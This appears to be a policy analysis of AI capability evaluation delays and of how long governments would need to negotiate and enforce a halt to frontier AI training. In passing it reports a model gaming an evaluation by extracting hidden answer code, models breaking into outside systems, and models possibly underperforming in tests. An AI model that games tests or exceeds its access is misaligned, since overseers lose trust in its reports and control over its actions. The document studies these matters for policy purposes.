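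AI can progress at different rates in mathematics and software, even though work in both can be checked automatically. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on the software index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Failure also has milder consequences in mathematics. A failed proof attempt wastes some computing time and nobody else notices, whereas a failed attack can alert defenders and a failed experiment uses up materials.

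Other differences could make the lead time shorter for dangerous tasks than for mathematics. Proving the Riemann hypothesis required new ideas, while many attacks only combine known methods. Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, whereas an attacker does not need to understand why an attack works. They do not yet fully understand this proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide still reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

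## How much of the lead time reaches decision-makers

Mathematical discoveries reach the public quickly. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four days after finishing it. Governments usually learn of dangerous skills more slowly. The developer must first disclose its own results or let outsiders test the model, the test must be good enough to reveal the skill, and the result must reach officials. The time these steps take is the detection delay, which is subtracted from the lead time.

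### Internal use before outside tests

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes misbehaviour that Anthropic's monitoring caught during internal use. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations itself.

There seems to be no published figure for how long internal use usually lasts, but dates can give rough limits. The model's knowledge ended in June 2026 and the system card appeared on 1 September, so Anthropic can hardly have used the finished version for more than three months before release. It may have used earlier versions for longer.

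On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that after internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI had published its own results for GPT-6 Astra by 28 September, so independent evidence came at most about seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A government willing to act on the announcement could have started before AISI published. But failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and another developer might have disclosed nothing until release.

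Outsiders sometimes test a model before its release, but on the developer's terms. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. In August 2026, the White House completed the US government's voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

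Governments could learn sooner if developers had to notify them before internal use begins. Developers already run some checks at that stage. For example, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview for harmful tendencies before deploying it internally.

### The time a test takes

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but technical failures often force restarts. Reviewers then have to check for cheating and confirm that the model had enough tokens.

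The delay between a model's release and its published time horizon varies. METR published GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, the month of its release. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, but METR did not add it to its time-horizon results until 3 February 2026, more than two months later.

METR also skips some models because it has limited capacity. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. If a skipped model is the first to have a skill, METR will date the skill to a later model. Other evaluators can fill some of these gaps, as AISI did when it tested GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges.

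Even a completed test may not produce a clear result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

Evaluators can work faster if they accept narrower evidence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment a week later. CAISI (2026) calls the results preliminary. They came from a small set of tests, chiefly one benchmark with 41 software flaws and one cyber range.

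### Tests that new models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer measure improvement. It can still show when models crossed a low threshold, but not when they cross one above the highest level it can measure.

In its February 2026 progress report, METR already described the suite of software tasks introduced in January as "nearly saturated". METR warned in May about time horizons above 16 hours and did not have its first results from a new suite until November, so governments went more than six months without a reliable METR figure for models above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even with the new suite.

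Replacing a test can also make older results harder to compare. When METR switched test suites in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

Public tests of hacking skills had the same problem. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company considered these tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in calling standard tests inadequate, but AISI's results also suggest that they are. Without a token limit, models succeed so often on AISI's isolated tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

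A harder replacement may not last long either, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. If evaluators start work on a replacement only after a test is saturated, the time needed to build it (five months for Zero Energy) adds to the detection delay.

Saturation can also make a warning easy to dismiss. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the effect on simulated people.

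### Interrupted tests and restricted reports

AISI detected its security incident on 28 July 2026, reported it on 4 August, and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity about two months later, in the week of 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests.

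OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra three days after AISI disclosed the incident, so the pause came when governments had particular reason to want the riskiest tests. AISI still published some results for the model in September. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had also slowed its testing after its models broke into outside systems. Such incidents are more likely with capable models, so tests may stop when their results matter most.

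Results can also stay inside one government. In June 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Gizmodo, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI could still inform American officials, but other governments would have learned less. CAISI nevertheless published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

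AISI's estimate of how fast cyber skills were improving could also have reached British officials three months before the public. AISI calculated the 4.7-month doubling time in February 2026 but did not publish it until May.

For an international halt, the detection delay lasts until every government that must agree has the evidence and accepts it. Governments may be less willing to accept the evidence if the testing methods are unclear. When CAISI began a new round of voluntary evaluations in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that its standards for them were still unknown.

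### Tests that understate ability

Even evaluators who test a model promptly can conclude that its skills emerged later than they did, often because they set a small inference budget (the amount of computing a model may use on an attempt). In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

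On The Last Ones, the extra tokens improved Claude Opus 4.6's performance about as much as 13 months of progress would have, at the rate successive models had been improving with the smaller budget. The actual delay would have been shorter because progress sped up soon afterwards.

Using a 100-million-token budget requires no technical skill, and a run of that size with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85. An attacker could easily spend more on an attempt than an evaluator who used 2.5 million tokens. AISI's 2.5-million-token limit on isolated tasks is reasonable because a fixed budget makes models from different years comparable, but a test designed to measure a trend may be a poor basis for deciding when to halt.

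*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar effect on a separate set of hacking tasks. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry tasks it had failed, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the paper's 5.7-month doubling time. This probably overstates the effect of the budget, because a second attempt can also succeed by luck.

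Better scaffolding has the same effect as a larger budget. The UK AI Security Institute reported that on SWE-bench in late 2024, the best outside scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic setup. New models with basic scaffolding did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. An evaluator who used only the basic setup would therefore have detected a skill at least one generation late. By late 2025, the gap between the best scaffolding and a basic setup appeared to be shrinking.

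The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It often cannot train them further, and it does not always use the largest possible budget or build scaffolding for a particular task. A model may also perform below its ability in tests.

### Open-weight models and a second deadline

A halt that comes too late to prevent the first dangerous model could still prevent open-weight models from matching it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four months behind closed ones on an index of general benchmarks and eight months behind on METR's time horizons. The institute suggested that the estimates might differ because open models struggle more with long tasks or because their developers concentrate on popular benchmarks.

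The low and high ends of the 2026 estimate for cyber skills, four and seven months, come from different kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on isolated tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, which test whole attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models may therefore catch up on component tasks sooner than on whole attacks, although AISI considers the evidence from the ranges weaker because it has few ranges.

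The lag also depends on the threshold used to measure it. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones three months after the first closed model did, but in only 1 of 10 attempts. It averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, so the first success made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

Releasing a model's weights creates a deadline because the release can't be reversed, whereas the developer of a closed model can still monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Open models may also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

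The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. A test that began after the weights were published would have been too late to affect the decision to publish them.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, governments will have that long to prevent an open equivalent after the first dangerous closed model appears. This assumes the closed model's weights remain secure. The estimate covers only cyber skills, since AISI did not measure the lag for biology or AI research.

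### Subtracting the delays from 12 months

Suppose 12 months pass between the day a company has a model with a dangerous component skill and the day a company has one that can carry out the whole task. The table gives plausible delays before decision-makers learn of the component skill.

| Delay | Assumed length | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use before outsiders test the model | 2 months | A guess, within the three-month limit estimated for Mythos 5.1 |
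| A weak test misses the skill in the first model | 2.5 months | One model generation, as from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Running the test | 0.5 months | METR's minimum of one to two weeks |
| Reporting the result | 0.5 months | At most 19 days from AISI's last GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy to press coverage |
| Total | 5.5 months | |

The usable lead time is then

12 − 5.5 = 6.5 months.

This calculation assumes that evaluators test the next model, that no incident interrupts them, that their test can measure the chosen threshold, and that all the necessary governments accept the first report.

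The remaining lead time also depends on how the 12 months are measured. If they run from the first success on a weak test, the missed generation came before the start and should not be deducted again, which leaves nine months. If they run from one public release to another, internal use still shortens the lead time by two months, because the dangerous model exists inside the company before its release.

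A two-month pause like AISI's would reduce the 6.5 months to 4.5. If evaluators instead had to spend five months building a harder test, only 1.5 months would remain. A small token budget could eliminate the usable lead time if it delayed detection by ten months, as the retried hacking tasks suggest it might. If evaluators could test models from the first day of internal use, with good scaffolding and a large token budget, governments would have 11 months of lead time.

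For open-weight models, the lag adds four to seven months to the original 6.5, so governments would have 10.5 to 13.5 months to stop the release of an open model that could carry out the whole task.

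## How long it takes to negotiate and enforce a halt

Once governments know that a model has a dangerous component skill, they still have to agree on a halt and carry it out. Nobody has yet negotiated a halt to AI training, so estimates of how long it would take come from agreements on other dangerous technologies and from draft AI treaties written by researchers.

### The record of past agreements

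| Agreement | Warning | Start of talks | Agreed or signed | In effect | Working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium | March 1954 | July 1958 | August to October 1958 | November 1958 | none agreed; each side used its own detectors |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963, with each side's own detectors |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974; ozone hole reported May 1985 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | countries' own reports; compliance procedure from 1990 |
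| Chemical Weapons Convention | First World War | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| Iran nuclear deal, interim | August 2002 | March 2013 | November 2013 | January 2014 | January 2014 |
| Iran nuclear deal, final | August 2002 | February 2014 | July 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 |
| Pause on recombinant DNA research | June 1973 | April 1974 | July 1974 | July 1974 | none |

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later, but the nuclear powers kept testing for another four and a half years. They then stopped quickly. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October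 if the Soviet Union did the same. The last Soviet test before the halt took place on 3 November, ten weeks after the offer.

The nuclear testing moratorium was not required by any treaty, and it lasted less than three years. In late August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests before the end of the year, so it must have prepared many of them while the moratorium was in effect.

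Talks on a permanent ban on nuclear tests had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in ten days to ban all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect. The treaty took effect in October. But those ten days followed almost five years of talks, so they show only how quickly governments can finish a negotiation when they already know one another's positions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better verification.

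The comparison with AI is imperfect. Other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run gives off no such signal. Governments also owned the bombs, whereas private companies train most frontier models.

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Formal talks on the protocol then took nine months, and another 15 months passed before it took effect. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits. The protocol also required little at first, since it began with a freeze and spread the cuts over a decade.

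A halt to AI training would have to take full effect at once, and AI developers have no substitute to sell. It would also need faster detection of cheating than the ban on the chemical CFC-11 had. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, but scientists did not report the rise until 2018.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years from the start of formal talks to its entry into force. It needed 65 ratifications and gave international inspectors access to private chemical plants. Passing national laws to implement a treaty can take even longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the United States passed its implementing law in 1998, a year after the convention took effect.

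The interim deal with Iran was much faster. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in March 2013, and Iran and six world powers reached an agreement that November. It took effect 57 days later. Because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already worked at the sites, they were able to confirm the same day that Iran had stopped its most advanced uranium enrichment. The final deal took another 20 months to negotiate and six more to put into practice.

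The US Senate did not have to approve the Iran deal as a treaty, which saved time but also made it easy for the United States to leave in 2018. The deal also restricted only one country, under pressure from several stronger ones, whereas an AI halt would restrict the strongest powers.

Without a government order, scientists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Participants at a conference raised concerns about the danger in June 1973. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a call for a pause, and laboratories around the world appear to have followed it. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists replaced the pause with guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued its own rules in June 1976.

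The pause was quick because it covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field whose leading scientists had asked for it. Most of them would lose little by working on something else for a few months. AI companies compete for customers and investment, and a company that paused alone would risk losing both.

The fast agreements were narrow or temporary, and most needed no new verification system. Governments postponed the hardest questions, such as underground tests or the long-term limits on Iran's nuclear programme. They could also agree quickly to a provisional suspension of AI training, but that would leave the hardest questions open.

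### The steps of an AI halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, wrote the most detailed draft treaty for a halt. MIRI's November 2025 draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

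The draft and other proposals give times for some of the steps of a halt, but not for the political ones.

| Step | Time given in the proposals |
|---|---|
| Confirming the trigger | none |
| Political decision | none |
| Legal orders to companies | none |
| Locating the largest computing sites | 1 day with preparation; otherwise days or weeks |
| Locating every site above the draft's size limit | 120 days or two years |
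| Stopping training runs | none |
| Access for an inspection | 24 hours after approval |
| Secure monitoring hardware | 2 to 5 years |
| Explanation of a suspected violation | 5 days |
| Ending a confirmed violation | none |

#### Confirming the trigger and ordering the halt

MIRI's draft has no trigger because its limits apply from the day the treaty takes effect. For a conditional halt, governments would first have to agree that a model had shown the defined capability. The investigation of the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013 is a rough guide to how long that could take. United Nations inspectors were already in Damascus and reported 26 days after the attack. AI evaluators could run a prepared test faster, but a government whose company had built the model would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

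The legal orders could take hours or years, depending on whether governments already have the power to issue them. On 11 September 2001, American aviation authorities ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and cleared the country's airspace in about two and a half hours. They had the authority, they knew where the aircraft were, and the pilots were used to following their instructions. Governments that lacked equivalent powers over data centres would need new laws, which companies might challenge in court. MIRI suggests that the US government could take control of AI chips under its existing power to seize private property for public use if it pays compensation.

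#### Locating the computing sites

Under MIRI's draft, any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be registered and monitored. An appendix proposes starting with the largest sites.

| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time the site needs to reach the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
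| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

Except at the very largest sites, the deadlines fall before a site could finish a prohibited run started on the first day, so the schedule leaves little opportunity for cheating if everyone meets it. But the first deadline is realistic only because MIRI assumes that governments have already been tracking all sites above 1,000 chips. The draft's main text is stricter than the appendix, since it gives countries 120 days to register every site above the limit. Its commentary suggests a slower start, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000.

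Satellites can detect sites with 10,000 chips or more by their size, heat and power lines. MIRI is unsure how easily governments could find sites with 1,000 chips, and thinks sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Sales records would help, but they miss smuggled chips. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

#### Stopping runs and checking that they stay stopped

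A developer can stop a training run almost immediately, but it can also restart the run from a saved copy, so other countries would need continuing evidence that the run had not resumed. Power use alone would not be enough evidence, because a data centre also uses a lot of electricity when it runs existing models for customers. Inspectors could instead require the operator to replace the fast connections between chips with slower ones, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a model does. As a last resort, MIRI's draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

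Studies disagree about how soon verification could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. MIRI considers the treaty it proposes verifiable now. They differ mainly on how much access countries would accept. Harack and colleagues assume that rules must also cover small data centres and secret military uses without exposing what they do. MIRI relies on inspectors inside data centres and is willing to have chips switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concludes that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. The three studies are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on all of them.

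Secure monitoring hardware would make inspections less intrusive. MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop hardware that could resist a capable state, although weaker versions might be ready within months. Fitting such hardware to existing chips might take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

Verification would at first depend heavily on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three of them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, need relatively little preparation. The other three use chips or attached devices and could probably be evaded until researchers solve several technical problems. Interviews and whistleblowers can work well against a project with thousands of employees, but less well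 against a small group that a government has chosen for its loyalty.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about a first version. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a way to run agreed checks on private data without revealing it. The method uses security features already in new AI chips, but Harack warns that these may not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A more robust system would take a few years.

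#### Inspections and violations

Under MIRI's draft, a country has to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. That is probably too little time to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but enough to delete files. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must also approve each inspection, and either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure without this veto, but no country used it in the convention's first 25 years.

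Under the draft, a country suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the chemical convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. It doesn't estimate how long these would take to work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to respond to violations as an open research question. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, nine years before the final deal. A country that resisted sanctions for even one year could complete several training runs, so the threat of sanctions would have to deter violations.

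### Negotiating before or after the signal

These times allow a rough comparison between a halt that governments negotiate after a warning and a conditional halt they agreed to and prepared for in advance.

| Step | Negotiated after the warning | Agreed and prepared in advance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the warning | 1 month | 1 month | Ghouta investigation |
| Negotiation | 8 months | none | Iran interim deal |
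| Bringing the halt into effect | 2 months | 2 weeks | Iran interim deal; a guess for the conditional halt |
| Finding and stopping sites above 1,000 chips | 1 month | 10 days | a guess without preparation; MIRI's schedule with it |
| Total | 12 months | about 2 months | |

The 12-month total is optimistic. It would be about 27 months with the Montreal Protocol's times for negotiation and entry into force, and more than 17 years with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. These totals all leave out the time before governments decide to negotiate, which was more than four years for nuclear testing.

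If the United States and China suspended their largest training runs while they negotiated, as the nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958, the first halt might take a few months to arrange instead of a year. MIRI estimates that a halt by these two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. A halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company reached the same level. A joint suspension would therefore leave time to bring in other countries, if neither side cheated.

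A conditional halt moves the negotiation earlier but does not shorten it. Governments would still need months or years to agree on the trigger, the tests and the inspections. If they started fitting monitoring hardware to chips in December 2026, and already knew where the chips were, MIRI's estimate suggests they would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. If the dangerous capability appeared before then, they would have signed an agreement they could not yet enforce.

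Governments may find it easier to sign an agreement that requires nothing of them until a trigger occurs. Each can hope that the trigger will never occur, or that it will occur when its own companies are ahead. For the same reason, governments may sign without preparing for a halt. They might also discourage tests that could activate the trigger, or dispute the results when it becomes clear what they would lose by stopping.

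The final Iran deal included a mechanism to overcome such disputes. If a participant reported serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No country could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and the mechanism did not make them comply.

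An AI agreement could use the same default, so that training stops after a positive test unless the parties vote to let it continue. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting a network of safety institutes order a pause, which would also prevent one government from vetoing it. Both arrangements require governments to give up some control in advance, which would make the original agreement harder to reach.

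The effort to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons suggests that a halt can be negotiated and carried out faster when the treaty, inspectors and methods already exist. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan within four weeks of the Ghouta attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 31 October, ten weeks after the attack, inspectors had confirmed that Syria had destroyed its declared production equipment. However, investigators later concluded that the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017, so the quick destruction of what a government declares does not prove that it declared everything.

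### What continues after training stops

After training stops, users can still get more out of existing models with better scaffolding and larger inference budgets. MIRI's draft limits changes to a model's weights but does not restrict new prompting methods. It provides for repeated tests of models, partly because a new method could make an old model much more capable.

The draft would also let developers use up to 10²³ operations of further training to adapt models trained before the halt. They would need no approval below 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips can perform in about a week. MIRI set these limits partly because people can already download the weights of many powerful models, so a treaty could not stop small changes to them.

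Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit on computing power. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could fit within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. A single discovery can also have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

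For this reason MIRI would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It estimates that leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. But governments would first have to agree on which research to ban, and this could lengthen the negotiation considerably, because much ordinary software and chip research might also make AI training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to enforce such a ban but takes no position on what it should cover.

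Models can now do part of this research. When MIRI wrote its draft, it thought that existing models were not obviously able to advance AI much by doing research. METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes that assumption doubtful. A halt might therefore have to restrict how companies use their existing models as well as what they train. MIRI considers limits on use much harder to verify, since inspectors would have to distinguish prohibited research from the ordinary programming that models do for customers.

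A trigger for a halt needs a safety margin. If governments stop training when the best model is just short of a dangerous capability, its users may reach that capability through better scaffolding during the halt. Governments would have to set the trigger low enough to allow for such gains, but the halt would then start earlier and be harder to justify politically.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss shared rules for frontier AI, but not a halt. On 9 November 2026, a group of states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories recognised the value of sharing warnings of serious harm and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism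 would help.

Companies that have tested their shutdown procedures could obey a halt order faster, and shared warnings would reduce the detection delay. But the agreement sets no deadlines and does not specify any capability that would require a shutdown. Developers accept outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power.

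The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists only six, perhaps because the agreement remained open to new signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, so the agreement does not bind the two governments that a halt would need most.

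Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

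If countries met this deadline, the framework would exist by late November 2027. It could supply parts of a conditional halt, especially tests that several governments accept. However, Guterres did not call for a halt, and agreeing on a framework would not put inspectors in data centres. A year would also be fast by past standards. The Montreal Protocol took more than a year just to enter into force after countries signed it.

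Direct talks between the United States and China have produced little that would help to enforce a halt. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI, held their first formal meeting in May 2024, and declared in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They took a year to reach that single commitment, which required neither country to stop training models or admit inspectors.

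Work on the technical tools has also been slow. The field of AI verification began in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world still lacked the tools to pace progress at the frontier. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop these tools. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) had proposed a dedicated programme at a US Department of Energy national laboratory.

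### Crisis and rivalry

A severe shock could make all of these steps much faster. Baker and colleagues cite the September 2001 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as threats that led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Seventeen days after the 2001 attacks, the Security Council required every state to act against the financing of terrorism. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later.

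A few features of AI would also favour a quick agreement. The United States and China lead most frontier development, so two governments could settle the main terms. Most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Governments could therefore stop most frontier training by controlling a few sites and suppliers.

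But the rapid agreements after 2001 and Chernobyl required little of the major powers. Sharing news of a nuclear accident does not weaken a country against its rivals, whereas stopping AI training might. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent talks to agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals in the START treaty. Countries negotiating an AI halt would also fear that their rivals had hidden chips or a secret military project. Harack and colleagues note that better ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War, which suggests that governments can reduce this fear by investing in verification early enough.

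The kind of warning also affects how long a halt takes. The 2001 attacks, Chernobyl and Ghouta were disasters that everyone could see, whereas a lead time begins with a test score, which experts may dispute and the public may never hear about. Governments acted on scientific evidence about CFCs, but only 13 years after the first warning. Recombinant DNA is a better precedent for acting on a danger that had not yet caused harm, but the pause still came 13 months after the first concerns.

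A serious AI incident short of catastrophe could give governments a political reason to act that a test score does not. By then, some or all of the lead time might already have passed. Crisis diplomacy would therefore help most if governments had already prepared the legal powers, the list of sites and the inspection methods, and had only to decide to use them.
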